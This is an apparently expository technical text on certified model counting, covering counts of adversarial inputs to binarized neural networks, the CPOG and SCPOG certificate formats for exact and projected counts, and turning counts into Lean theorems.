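Clause 3 makes the neuron's output false, so at most one of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ can be true. The solver tries setting $x_3$ to true. The fourth rule then forces $x_1$ to be false and $x_2$ to be true, which violates clause 1. The solver records the two clauses it derived from the neuron and continues.

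| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_3$ | The neuron, with clause 3 |
| 5 | $x_2 \lor \neg x_3$ | The neuron, with clause 3 |
| 6 | $\neg x_3$ | RUP with clauses 4, 1 and 5 |
| 7 | $\neg x_1$ | RUP with clauses 6 and 2 |
| 8 | $\neg x_2$ | RUP with clauses 7 and 1 |
| 9 | $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ | The XOR |
| 10 | The empty clause | RUP with clauses 7, 6, 9 and 8 |

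To check step 4, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, which makes $x_1$ and $x_3$ true. It also derives from clause 3 that $x_4$ is false. Two of the neuron's literals are true, so its output should be true, which contradicts clause 3. The checker therefore accepts the clause. It uses the same procedure for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, where it only has to count the true and false literals.

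In step 9, the two negations in the XOR cancel, leaving $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 = 1$, so at least one of the three variables must be true. But steps 6 to 8 have made all three false.

The extended checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, stores each neuron's literals as a row of bits that covers only the range of variable numbers the neuron uses. Encoders usually number the neurons layer by layer, so a neuron with 100 inputs needs a row of about 100 bits, however many variables the formula has. As with the earlier checker, the correctness proof in HOL4 extends to the machine code.

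Certification restricted the solver a little. CryptoMiniSat normally replaces one variable with another when it finds they are always equal. Justifying this replacement inside a neuron would require a single step that combines the neuron with two clauses (or an XOR). The format has no such step, so Yang and colleagues turned off replacement inside neurons. They also stopped the solver from using neurons and XORs during distillation, a phase in which it shortens clauses.

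### What had to be proved again

The guarantee proved for ApproxMC in Isabelle already covers any kind of formula that satisfies one equation about adding XORs. In the Archive of Formal Proofs, *Theory CertCheck* treats the certificate checker just as generally, and *Theory CertCheck_CNF_XOR* specializes it to formulas made of clauses and XORs.

Yang and colleagues therefore mainly had to write a counterpart of this second file for formulas that also contain neurons. It defines what a BNN constraint looks like and when an assignment satisfies it, then shows that the equation about XORs still holds. This is not difficult, because the formula keeps its XORs separate from its neurons. The theorem about accepted certificates and everything about probability carry over unchanged.

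The new definition is short, but the meaning of every certified count depends on it. If it used "more than $k$" instead of "at least $k$", the small neuron would fire on one of its eight possible inputs instead of four. Isabelle would also accept this wrong definition. HOL4 has its own definition of a BNN constraint, and as with XORs, no proof connects it to the Isabelle definition.

The new tools are ApproxMCCert-BNN, which counts and writes certificates, and CertCheck-BNN, which checks them.

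### Results

Yang and colleagues ran both pairs of tools on all 960 questions with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Each tool had 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per question. The last column is the average time for counting and checking together, including a penalty for each failure.

| Tools | Counted, with certificate | Fully certified | Average with penalty (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
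| ApproxMCCert and CertCheck, on clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) | 19,256 |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN and CertCheck-BNN, on neurons | 832 | 827 (86%) | 3,068 |

With neurons, all but five of the certificates passed. On the questions that both pairs certified, the new tools were 218 times faster on average. This ratio comes from at most 41 questions, presumably the easiest for the clause-based tools, so it is weak evidence of the speedup on harder ones.

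The penalized averages are only consistent with counting each failure as 20,000 seconds. Without these penalties, certified counts averaged about 345 seconds each, and counting alone averaged about 127 seconds. Checking therefore took roughly twice as long as counting, compared with 4.6 times as long on the general test set.

Yang and colleagues also compared counters that write no certificates, this time with 4 gigabytes of memory.

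| Counter | Input | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|
| GANAK (exact) | Clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | Neurons | 868 |

PBCount, an exact counter for pseudo-Boolean formulas, solved none of the questions. The three approximate counters use the same basic algorithm, so the differences in their results come mostly from how their solvers represent neurons. The counter that uses inequalities needs no helper variables and solved 46 more questions than the one that uses clauses. The counter that represents each neuron as a whole solved 52 more than the one that uses inequalities.

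Certification loses few counts here. ApproxMC-BNN counted 868 questions without certificates, and 827 have a certified count. The certified runs had four times as much memory, so the loss at equal memory may be somewhat larger. Still, more questions have a certified count than ApproxMC-PB could count without certificates. The loss is much larger on clauses, from 770 counted to 41 certified. Preprocessing, which helped uncertified counters a lot on the general test set, did poorly on these formulas, and Yang and colleagues turned it off.

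Counting is much harder than finding a single adversarial input. Without proofs, CryptoMiniSat-BNN needed at most 75 seconds on each of the 960 questions to decide whether any adversarial input exists. ApproxMC-BNN failed to finish counting within 5,000 seconds on 92 of them.

### Questions with no adversarial inputs

No adversarial input exists for 125 of the 960 questions. Yang and colleagues used these 125 to test certified solving separately from counting, and gave each tool 500 seconds.

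| Solver and checker | Solved | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr, on clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB, on inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN, on neurons | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver, solved nearly all of them, but VeriPB could check only about half of its proofs in time. Yang and colleagues used a 2023 release of VeriPB and did not run its formally verified checker, which would have added a step, so the comparison gives the pseudo-Boolean tools an easier task.

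These questions are also the ones with a count of zero. An accepted zero is exact, like any accepted count below the threshold, and a single UNSAT proof certifies it. Up to 125 of the 827 certified counts are zeros, so fewer than 827 are estimates. These zeros are useful for showing that a network has no adversarial inputs near a given image.

### How small the test questions are

The networks are tiny by current standards, and most of the questions cover few inputs. A 100-pixel image has 5,051 variants with up to two changed pixels, including the image itself. All 480 questions about hardened networks and 120 of the others cover this many inputs. The remaining 360 each cover 161,700 images with three changed pixels, about 3.9 million with four, or about 75.3 million with five.

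A computer can run the network on each of these images and count the different labels. Even for the largest network and 75.3 million images, this takes about 3.8 trillion one-bit multiplications. Processors can do 64 of these at once, so the count should take minutes on a single core. It would be exact, and because it would come from the network itself, a mistake in the formula couldn't affect it.

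These 960 questions therefore show that certified counting can handle formulas from real BNNs, but they can be answered without it. Certified counting becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to try. Changing ten pixels already allows about 17 trillion images, and NPAQ's other applications had even larger input spaces. One estimated how often a hidden trigger in the input makes a manipulated network give the attacker's chosen label, with up to $2^{96}$ inputs. Another tested for biased predictions on census data, with up to $2^{66}$ inputs. The 2025 tests didn't include these questions, so it is unclear how well the new tools would handle them.

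Random sampling is another alternative that takes little computation when adversarial inputs are common. In the NPAQ experiments, the average share of nearby images with a different label ranged from 10% to 39%, depending on the network and the number of changed pixels. If the share is 11%, about 200 random images are enough to estimate it within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. But Baluta and colleagues point out that sampling fails for rare events. If one input in a trillion violates a property, a sample of a million will almost certainly contain no violations, while ApproxMC's guarantee is the same for rare and common violations.

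### The formula and the trained network

CertCheck-BNN certifies a count of the assignments that satisfy a particular list of neurons and a property, up to the usual tolerance and failure probability. Its input is a formula rather than the trained network, so it cannot check whether that list describes the network someone plans to use.

A separate program has to produce the list from the trained weights. It must compute the whole-number thresholds and express which of the ten outputs is largest and how many pixels may change. Baluta and colleagues proved on paper that their encoding rules preserve the count, but the program that applies those rules could still contain mistakes.

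Keeping neurons whole makes this part easier to trust. NPAQ used a software library to turn neurons into clauses, and a fault there could have changed the count without any later check detecting it. The new input format removes that translation and gives each neuron one line, with its input literals, threshold and output. Someone could compare a few hundred such lines with the trained network, by hand or with a short script, which isn't realistic for six million clauses. A safety argument still has to cover the step from the trained network to these lines.

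### Larger and quantized networks

Yang and colleagues suggest future work on large binarized models for vision and language, and on quantized networks, whose weights and values have a few bits each instead of one. No certified count for either seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Most of the recent work on BNNs is about deciding whether an adversarial input exists, not counting how many there are. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) improves the integer programming formulation of this problem. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Durasinovic and colleagues, 2025) uses polynomial optimization. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) studies the problem's computational complexity.

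*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to count inputs. Once a BDD represents all the inputs of interest, a program can compute their exact number in one pass through the graph. The count therefore needs no error tolerance $\varepsilon$ or failure probability $\delta$, but a user would still need evidence that the BDD matches the network.

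For ordinary networks with real-valued weights, certified results are only beginning to appear, even for yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no fully verified proof checker existed for the usual verification tools. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have worked on a certified checker for proofs from Marabou, one of these tools.

Quantized networks look like the more natural next step for counting, because their inputs still consist of bits. The guarantee in Isabelle would carry over as it does for BNNs, and testing the listed solutions should still take little computation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given assignment satisfies a formula over fixed-width integers. It would be harder to build a solver that combines integer arithmetic with long XORs and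 writes proofs that a verified checker can follow. For BNNs, that took two counters and one new proof step, but multiplying and adding numbers of several bits would need considerably more.

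## CPOG: certificates for exact counts

A certificate for an exact count can prove the number itself, because an exact count needs no tolerance and no random bits. ApproxMC's certificates show only that a run followed the randomized procedure correctly, so the failure probability $\delta$ remains. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) describe a certificate for exact counts, called CPOG, and a checker that they proved correct in the proof assistant Lean 4. They published a first version in 2023.

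The CPOG method converts a formula into a circuit whose models are easy to count, then proves that the two have the same models.

### Circuits that are easy to count

Exact counters split the problem instead of listing every solution. They pick a variable, count the solutions in which it is true and those in which it is false, and add the two numbers. They also check whether the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, and if so, they count each group separately and multiply the counts. A knowledge compiler works the same way but records these steps as a Boolean circuit. Bryant and colleagues use D4, a compiler by Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis.

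A partitioned-operation graph (POG) is a circuit of AND and OR nodes, called products and sums, that obeys two rules:

- The arguments of a product have no variables in common.
- The arguments of a sum have no models in common, so no assignment makes two of them true.

The introduction's formula $F = (a \lor b) \land (c \lor d)$ breaks the second rule because $a$ and $b$ can both be true. Replacing $a \lor b$ with $a \lor (\neg a \land b)$ keeps the same models and ensures that only one side of the disjunction can be true at a time. Doing the same for $c$ and $d$ gives a POG with five nodes.

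We count its models by computing, for each node, the fraction of all assignments that make it true. A variable is true in half of them. A product multiplies the fractions of its arguments, a sum adds them, and a negation subtracts the fraction from 1.

| Node | Definition | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $\neg a \land b$ | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| $s$ | $a \lor p$ | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |
| $q$ | $\neg c \land d$ | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
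| $t$ | $c \lor q$ | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |
| $r$ (root) | $s \land t$ | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 |

There are 16 assignments, so $F$ has 9 models.

The arithmetic is right only if the circuit obeys both rules. For example, the formula $(a \lor b) \land (a \lor c)$ has 5 models among 8 assignments. Each clause holds for 3/4 of the assignments, but the clauses share the variable $a$, so treating them as a product and multiplying these fractions would give an incorrect count of $8 \times 9/16 = 4.5$.

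The same circuit can also compute weighted counts, which are needed to answer reliability questions. If each variable of $F$ is independently true with probability 0.9, then $s$ is true with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and $F$ is true with probability $0.99^2 = 0.9801$.

A node can feed into several others, which keeps the circuit small. In an example from Bryant and colleagues, the condition $x_3 \leftrightarrow x_4$ must hold whether $x_1$ is true or false, and $x_2$ must be false if $x_1$ is true. The POG contains one node for $x_3 \leftrightarrow x_4$, with fraction 1/2, and uses it in both cases. The case where $x_1$ is false contributes 1/4 and the case where it is true contributes 1/8, for a total of 3/8 of the 16 assignments, or 6 models. Without sharing, the circuit for one competition formula would have been 52,410 times as large.

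### A certificate for nine models

A CPOG certificate declares the nodes of the circuit and then proves that the circuit is equivalent to the formula. Each declaration introduces a new variable for the node, together with clauses that define its value. For the nodes $p$, $s$ and $r$ above, these clauses are

$$\begin{aligned}
p:&\quad (p \lor a \lor \neg b)(\neg p \lor \neg a)(\neg p \lor b)\\
s:&\quad (\neg s \lor a \lor p)(s \lor \neg a)(s \lor \neg p)\\
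r:&\quad (r \lor \neg s \lor \neg t)(\neg r \lor s)(\neg r \lor t).
\end{aligned}$$

The original variables determine the new ones, so the declarations do not change the number of solutions.

The checker enforces the two POG rules as it reads the declarations. It tracks which original variables lie below each node and rejects a product whose arguments share any. The two arguments of a sum can share variables and still exclude each other, so the checker needs a small proof that they do. Each sum comes with an exclusion hint, a list of clauses from which the checker derives by reverse unit propagation (RUP) that the two arguments are never both true. For $s$, it has to derive $\neg a \lor \neg p$, which is already one of the clauses that define $p$, so the hint contains just that clause.

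The next part of the proof, which takes three steps here, shows that the formula implies the circuit. It adds clauses until it reaches the single-literal clause $r$, which means that every solution of $F$ makes the root true.

| Clause added | RUP derivation |
|---|---|
| $s$ | Assume $s$ is false. Then $a$ must be false, so $b$ is true by the first clause of $F$. That makes $p$ true, which contradicts $s \lor \neg p$. |
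| $t$ | The same argument with $c$, $d$ and $q$ |
| $r$ | Since $s$ and $t$ are true, $r$ must be true. |

The proof that the circuit implies the formula works by deleting clauses. The checker permits a deletion only if the remaining clauses imply the deleted one. First the certificate deletes $t$ and $s$, using the same derivations that added them. Then it deletes the clauses of $F$. If $a$ and $b$ are both false, then $p$ is false, so $s$ is false, so $r$ is false, which contradicts the clause $r$. The remaining clauses therefore imply $a \lor b$, and it can be deleted. The deletion of $c \lor d$ works the same way.

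At the end, only the clause $r$ and the clauses defining the nodes remain, and together they describe the circuit. Every step preserved the solutions, so the circuit has exactly the models of $F$. The checker then counts the models from the leaves to the root and reports 9. Since this argument involves no probability, a correct checker can never accept 8 or 10.

### Why a count needs both directions

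An UNSAT proof establishes only one implication. In terms of circuits, it shows that the formula implies the constant "false". The opposite implication, from "false" to the formula, holds for every formula, so nobody has to prove it. When a formula has solutions, neither direction is automatic, and each rules out a different kind of wrong count. Here are three faulty circuits for $F$, all of which a buggy compiler could produce:

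| Circuit | Reported count | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| $a \land t$, which forgets the solutions with $a$ false | 6 | The formula implies the circuit |
| $s$ alone, which forgets the clause $c \lor d$ | 12 | The circuit implies the formula |
| $(a \lor b) \land t$, where $a$ and $b$ overlap | 12 | Exclusion hint |

The third circuit is equivalent to $F$, so both implications hold. Its count is wrong only because the sum double-counts the assignments where $a$ and $b$ are both true.

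UNSAT proofs can also include steps that could change a count. Some proof formats let a solver add a clause that rules out some solutions, provided at least one remains if there was one before. They also let it delete clauses without giving a reason, because a deletion can only make a contradiction harder to reach. Deleting $c \lor d$ from $F$, for example, raises the count from 9 to 12. CPOG therefore requires a RUP derivation for every addition and every deletion.

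Exclusion hints may also cite only the clauses that define nodes, never the clauses of the formula. Bryant and colleagues discovered that this restriction was necessary when they tried to prove their framework correct in Lean. For example, the formula $\neg a \land \neg b$ has one model, and a circuit could represent it as the negation of the sum $a \lor b$. A hint that cited the formula's clause $\neg a$ would appear to prove that $a$ and $b$ exclude each other, since no solution makes both true. But adding their fractions is valid only if they exclude each other under all assignments, not just the solutions. The sum would get the fraction $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, its negation would get 0, and the checker would certify that a formula with one model has none.

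### Where the proof comes from

D4 writes the circuit but no proof. A separate proof generator reads the formula and the circuit and produces the CPOG certificate. As with the earlier certificates, the user doesn't have to trust either program.

Proving that the circuit implies the formula is easier than proving the reverse. It takes one deletion per clause of the formula, each with a hint whose length is at most the number of nodes in the circuit. Proving that the formula implies the circuit can take exponentially many steps, because the proof may contain difficult UNSAT proofs. The generator has two ways of finding this second proof.

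One way to prove that the formula implies the circuit is to give a SAT solver the formula, the clauses that define the nodes, and the clause $\neg r$. If the implication holds, these clauses contradict each other. The generator takes the solver's UNSAT proof and adds the literal $r$ to every clause in it, which turns the final empty clause into the clause $r$.

The other way is to go through the circuit from the root, following the compiler's case splits and calling the SAT solver only where simple propagation isn't enough. To avoid repeating the work each time it reaches a shared node, the generator proves a lemma for that node once and then cites it. On 50 formulas with a lot of sharing, lemmas and a smaller optimization together shortened proofs by a median factor of 8.6.

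Bryant and colleagues compared the two methods on 90 of the smaller formulas. The single solver call was faster on most circuits with little sharing, and going through the circuit was faster on most of the others. They now choose between the methods, or combine them, based on the circuit's size and amount of sharing.

The single call also has the advantage of not depending on how the compiler found the circuit, so it can certify a count even after preprocessing has rewritten the formula. D4's preprocessing keeps the formula logically equivalent. With it turned on, the tools certified 82 of the 90 smaller formulas against the original input within 1,000 seconds, compared with 81 without it.

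### How many exact counts passed

In their main test, Bryant and colleagues used the 180 different public formulas from the weighted and unweighted tracks of the 2022 Model Counting Competition. They allowed 4,000 seconds per formula for D4 and 10,000 seconds for the remaining steps.

| Outcome | Formulas |
|---|---|
| In the test set | 180 |
| D4 produced a circuit | 123 |
| Both directions verified | 111 |
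| Only "the circuit implies the formula" verified | 7 |
| Nothing verified | 5 |

90% of the circuits that D4 produced passed a full check. Most of the failures were among the largest circuits, some of which needed more than a billion defining clauses. Some proof files exceeded 150 gigabytes.

The seven partial results are still useful, because if every model of the circuit is a model of the formula, the circuit's count is a proven lower bound. For a count of safety violations, however, an upper bound is usually more useful, and it requires proving the harder direction, that every model of the formula is a model of the circuit.

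Verification took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4, and at most 177 times as long. The slowest cases tended to be formulas with very few models, where the generator spent most of its time on UNSAT proofs.

The 111 successes come from a fast C checker that nobody has proved correct. Bryant and colleagues also ran the verified Lean checker on the 90 smaller formulas. On those that took the C checker more than a tenth of a second, the Lean checker took a median of 3.5 times as long, and at most 4.4 times. Fichte and Szeider later ran both checkers on 91 certificates. The Lean checker reported the correct count each time, while the C checker got some counts wrong.

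Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times while developing their tools and never found an incorrect result. That is good evidence that this version of D4 is reliable on this kind of formula, but a user with a different formula or a modified compiler would still want the certificate.

### Certificates for projected counts

CPOG counts solutions over all the variables in the formula, so it gives the wrong number if helper variables are free to vary. For example, the encoding in the introduction has 9 solutions instead of 7.

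Whether this happens depends on the encoding. The Tseitin encoding makes each helper equivalent to the part of the formula it stands for, so it preserves the count. The Plaisted–Greenbaum encoding omits the clauses for one direction of each equivalence. This makes the formula smaller but can leave helpers free, so the user has to count over the projection set $S$.

In 2025, Bryant, Tan and Heule, in *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation*, extended CPOG to projected counts. They call the new format SCPOG. Their example encodes $a \lor b$ with two helpers, $x$ and $y$:

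$$(a \lor x \lor y)(b \lor \neg x)(b \lor \neg y).$$

The formula has 8 solutions, but only 3 once we project onto $S = \{a, b\}$. D4 can produce a circuit that contains only the variables in $S$, and we can prove as before that the formula implies this circuit.

The other direction no longer works, because the circuit for $a \lor b$ contains neither $x$ nor $y$ and so cannot imply a clause such as $b \lor \neg x$. The new, weaker requirement is that for every setting of $a$ and $b$ that makes the circuit true, some values of $x$ and $y$ satisfy all the clauses. SCPOG certificates supply these values in additional parts of the circuit, which Bryant, Tan and Heule call Skolem nodes, after the logician Thoralf Skolem.

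| $a$ | $b$ | Helper values in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | None needed, since $a$ and $b$ already satisfy every clause |
| False | True | $x$ and $y$ both true |
| True | False | $x$ and $y$ both false |

For the first direction, the checker ignores the Skolem nodes and checks that the circuit includes every projected solution of the formula. For the second, it treats the helper values as extra conditions and checks that the extended circuit implies every clause. For example, the clause $b \lor \neg x$ fails only when $b$ is false and $x$ is true. In that case, the first two rows of the table don't apply and the third requires $x$ to be false, so the extended circuit implies the clause.

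The two versions of the circuit allow the same settings of $a$ and $b$. In general, this relies on the rule that the arguments of a product share no variables, including helper variables, so the helper values in one argument cannot conflict with those in another. The models of the circuit without Skolem nodes are therefore exactly the projected solutions of the formula.

D4 needed only small changes, since it already finds suitable helper values during its search and normally discards them. Size was the bigger problem. In the median competition formula, only 2% of the variables were in $S$, and one formula had 100 such variables out of 906,806. Adding the Skolem nodes made circuits a median of 34 times larger, and up to 4,857 times. To keep the files manageable, SCPOG leaves out the deletion steps, and the checker tests each clause directly on the circuit.

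Bryant, Tan and Heule tested SCPOG on 389 formulas from the 2024 competition.

| Stage | Formulas |
|---|---|
| In the test set | 389 |
| D4 produced a circuit within 1,000 seconds | 175 |
| Accepted by the fast checker in C | 172 |
| Accepted by the verified checker | 156 |

Proof generation ran out of time on three formulas, and the verified checker ran out of memory on another 16. On the 156 it accepted, the verified checker took a median of 1.5 times as long as the C checker. The tools handled almost everything that D4 compiled in 1,000 seconds, but D4 failed on more than half of the formulas. Giving D4 more time would not have helped much, because the resulting circuits were too large for the proof generator.

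For the verified checker, the team switched from Lean to HOL4 and CakeML, so the correctness proof extends to the machine code. They proved that if the checker accepts, the formula and the circuit have the same models on the variables in $S$, and the circuit obeys the two POG rules. The proof doesn't cover the separate program that computes the count from the circuit, whereas CPOG's Lean checker also has a proof for the counting step.

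The missing step uses only addition and multiplication, but the numbers can have hundreds of digits, and CPOG's unverified checker went wrong on this kind of arithmetic. A verified program for this step should be much easier to write than the checker was. Until someone adds one, a projected count from SCPOG depends on unverified arithmetic.

SCPOG could in principle certify exact counts for NPAQ's formulas, which also need projection. Nobody seems to have reported trying this.

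### Other proof systems for counting

CPOG has several competitors, which differ in what their certificates contain.

- Florent Capelli introduced kcps in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019). The certificate is the compiler's circuit, in which each dead end names a clause that the assignments leading there violate.
- CD4, by Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis (2021), is a modified version of D4 that improves on kcps. It annotates the circuit while compiling and also writes a proof of the clauses it learned on the way.
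- MICE, from Fichte, Hecher and Roland, in *Proofs for Propositional Model Counting*, has no circuit. Each line claims how many models a set of clauses has under a partial assignment, and rules combine these claims. For $F$, one rule adds 2 models with $a$ true and 1 with $a$ false to get 3 for $a \lor b$, and another multiplies this by the 3 for $c \lor d$.
- CLIP, by Chede, Chew and Shukla (2024), uses a circuit that computes a running count. If we go through all assignments in order, the circuit gives the number of models found so far. An ordinary propositional proof shows that this number increases exactly when the current assignment is a model.

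Researchers compare such systems by the length of their shortest proofs. One system simulates another if any proof in the second can be turned into a proof in the first that is at most polynomially longer. Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues show in *The Relative Strength of #SAT Proof Systems* (2024; journal version 2026) that CPOG simulates both MICE and kcps. Neither MICE nor kcps simulates the other, since each has short proofs for some formulas on which the other needs exponentially long ones, so CPOG is strictly stronger than both. Fichte and Szeider add that CLIP simulates all three.

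*Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche) shows that CD4's annotated circuits and MICE are equivalent after slight adaptations. It also finds that these systems closely match what current counters do. CPOG's additional strength may therefore matter little today but become useful when counters adopt new techniques.

Some formulas require exponentially large proofs in these systems, however good the proof generator is. Capelli's 2019 paper gives a family of formulas with two literals per clause and no negations for which every kcps certificate is exponentially large, because every circuit of the type D4 produces is exponentially large for them. D4 would therefore fail on these formulas too. *Proof Complexity of Propositional Model Counting*, by Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Spachmann, proves an exponential lower bound on the size of MICE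 proofs for another family.

CPOG has a stronger proof system than CD4, but its tools were slower in tests. Bryant and colleagues ran CD4 and their own CPOG tools on the 123 formulas that D4 had solved, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each complete run. CD4 finished 108 and CPOG finished 84. On formulas that both completed, CPOG was 7.8 times slower in the median. CD4 is probably faster because it records its reasons during compilation, whereas CPOG's generator has to reconstruct them afterwards.

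CD4 is fast, but it can't certify its own output when preprocessing is on, and it has no verified checker. Bryant and colleagues also found a gap in its checking method that could cause it to accept a wrong circuit. MICE also lacks a verified checker. It finished 76 of the 90 smaller formulas, against 82 for CPOG, and did worst on circuits with a lot of sharing because it can't reuse a result.

### Exact counters with a failure probability

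Some counters that people call exact can return a wrong number by chance. One is GANAK, which served as the exact counter in the BNN comparison. Its developers introduced it in 2019 as a "probabilistic exact" model counter.

The probability comes from how GANAK stores earlier results. While splitting a formula, a counter often reaches the same subformula many times, so it stores the subformula's count and reuses it. Storing whole subformulas takes a lot of memory, so GANAK stores a short random fingerprint of each one, called a hash. Two different subformulas can have the same hash, and then GANAK reuses the wrong count. For example, if it has stored a count of 3 for one subformula and then reaches another with 7 solutions and the same hash, it uses 3 for both.

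GANAK guarantees that the count is exactly right with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Unlike ApproxMC's guarantee, this one has no tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the rare run with a collision, there is no limit on how far off the count can be.

The probability can be very small. If a counter used 64-bit hashes and stored a million subformulas, about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs could collide, each with probability $2^{-64}$. The chance of any collision would be at most about 3 in 100 million. With a billion subformulas, this bound would rise to about 3%, so a long run needs longer hashes.

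Ganak2, the 2025 successor to GANAK, is still a probabilistic exact counter. Fichte and Szeider list GANAK among the counters that output only the count, and no certificate format for Ganak2 seems to have appeared by October 2026. A user therefore has to trust the program, its random bits and the value of $\delta$.

A certificate could remove this failure probability. If GANAK wrote its search down as a circuit, a collision would put a wrong subcircuit somewhere in it. If this changed the count, at least one of CPOG's checks would fail, and the user could rerun the counter with new random bits. Any count that passed would be exact, regardless of how the counter had found it.

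The exact counter SharpSAT-TD already has an extension that writes its circuit. Bryant and colleagues expect that their proof generator would only need to read a new file format to support another compiler that produces the same type of circuit as D4.

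## count-catcher: a count as a theorem

When CPOG's verified checker accepts a certificate for the formula $F = (a \lor b) \land (c \lor d)$, it prints the number 9. The correctness proof in Lean guarantees that 9 is the model count of the formula that the checker read from its input file. But the result is only a line of output, so Lean can't use it in another proof. Fichte and Szeider built count-catcher to turn CPOG certificates into Lean theorems.

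### From an accepted file to a theorem about objects

A user can learn three different things about $F$, each stronger than the one before:

- **A verdict:** the checker accepted this file and printed 9.
- **A count theorem:** the formula $(a \lor b) \land (c \lor d)$ over four variables has exactly 9 models.
- **A theorem about objects:** a diner who orders at least one of two starters and at least one of two main courses has exactly 9 possible orders.

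Anyone who relies on the verdict has to trust that the file contained the right formula. The count theorem involves no file, because its formula is a Lean term. The theorem about objects contains no formula, so a reader only has to understand what the diner may order.

*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents lrat-catcher, an earlier, similar tool for UNSAT proofs. Adding a clause or declaring another variable can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, but either change can alter a count. A count theorem therefore has to fix the exact formula and number of variables.

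### Four equalities

Let $X$ be the set of objects, $V$ the number of variables and $P$ the circuit from the certificate. The root of $P$ depends on $k$ of the variables, and $c$ settings of those $k$ variables make it true. count-catcher has to establish that

$$|X| \;=\; \#_V(F) \;=\; \#_V(P) \;=\; c \cdot 2^{V-k} \;=\; N,$$

where $\#_V$ is the number of models over all $V$ variables and $N$ is the claimed count.

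| Step | What happens inside Lean | What untrusted programs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to formula | The user defines $F$ and proves an encoding lemma | Nothing |
| Formula implies circuit | Lean assembles the clauses to refute | A refutation |
| Circuit implies formula | Lean evaluates the circuit on every clause | Nothing |
| Circuit to count | Lean checks the circuit's structure and computes $c$ | The circuit, with its exclusion hints |
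| Count to claimed number | Lean computes $c \cdot 2^{V-k}$ and compares | The number $N$ |

The encoding lemma shows that the objects and the models of $F$ correspond one to one. The user has to prove it, but only once for each kind of object.

To show that the formula implies the circuit, Lean checks a refutation of the clauses of $F$ together with the clauses that define the circuit's nodes and $\neg r$, where $r$ is the root. D4 and CPOG's generator produce the refutation, and a translator shortens it, for example by removing steps that the contradiction doesn't need. On seven test cases, the shortening made this check a median of 3.2 times faster. If the translator had a bug or worked from the wrong formula, Lean would reject its refutation, because Lean assembled the clauses itself.

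Lean checks the opposite direction without an outside proof. It works out which clauses each node of the circuit implies, from the leaves to the root. A literal implies every clause that contains it. A product implies a clause if at least one of its arguments does, and a sum implies a clause only if both do. In the circuit for $F$, both $a$ and $\neg a \land b$ imply the clause $a \lor b$, so their sum does too. The other half of the circuit implies $c \lor d$ in the same way. The root is the product of the two halves, so it implies both clauses.

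Lean does this for 63 clauses at a time, using one bit of a machine word for each clause. Fichte and Szeider reimplemented the method from SCPOG's checker in Lean for comparison, and the 63-clause method was 4.6 times as fast in the median.

The count uses whole numbers instead of CPOG's fractions. In the sum of $a$ and $\neg a \land b$, $a$ contributes 2 settings because $b$ is free, and the other argument contributes 1. That makes 3 for each half of the circuit and $3 \times 3 = 9$ for the root. All four variables occur below the root, so $N = 9$. An unused variable would raise $V - k$ to 1 and double the count. If the claimed number differs from $N$, the check fails without producing a theorem.

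CPOG's generator writes no certificates for unsatisfiable formulas, so count-catcher proves a count of zero from an UNSAT proof of $F$ instead.

### Latin squares of order 7 and 8

Latin squares, in which every row and column contains each symbol exactly once, are an example of how these pieces fit together. The formula has one variable for each combination of cell and symbol, so 343 for order 7 and 512 for order 8. Its clauses require exactly one symbol per cell and each symbol exactly once per row and column. The encoder, the encoding lemma and the symmetry lemmas described below take 983 lines of Lean.

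Most of the squares differ only in the order of their rows and columns. Each reduced square, with its first row and column in standard order, represents $n! \times (n-1)!$ squares. Even so, Fichte and Szeider could not produce a single certificate for all reduced squares of order 7, because generating it took more than 64 GB of memory. They therefore split the reduced squares by their second row.

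Order 4 is small enough to do by hand. The first row is 1234 and the second row must start with 2, which leaves three possibilities.

| Second row | As a permutation of the first row | Reduced squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2143 | Swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 | 2 |
| 2341 | One cycle through all four symbols | 1 |
| 2413 | One cycle through all four symbols | 1 |

The last two rows must have the same count. If we swap the symbols 3 and 4 and also swap the last two columns, the first row stays 1234 and 2341 becomes 2413. Reordering the remaining rows then puts the first column back in order. In general, second rows have the same count if their permutations have the same cycle lengths, so order 4 needs only two counts. The weighted sum is $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, and multiplying by $4! \times 3!$ gives 576 Latin squares.

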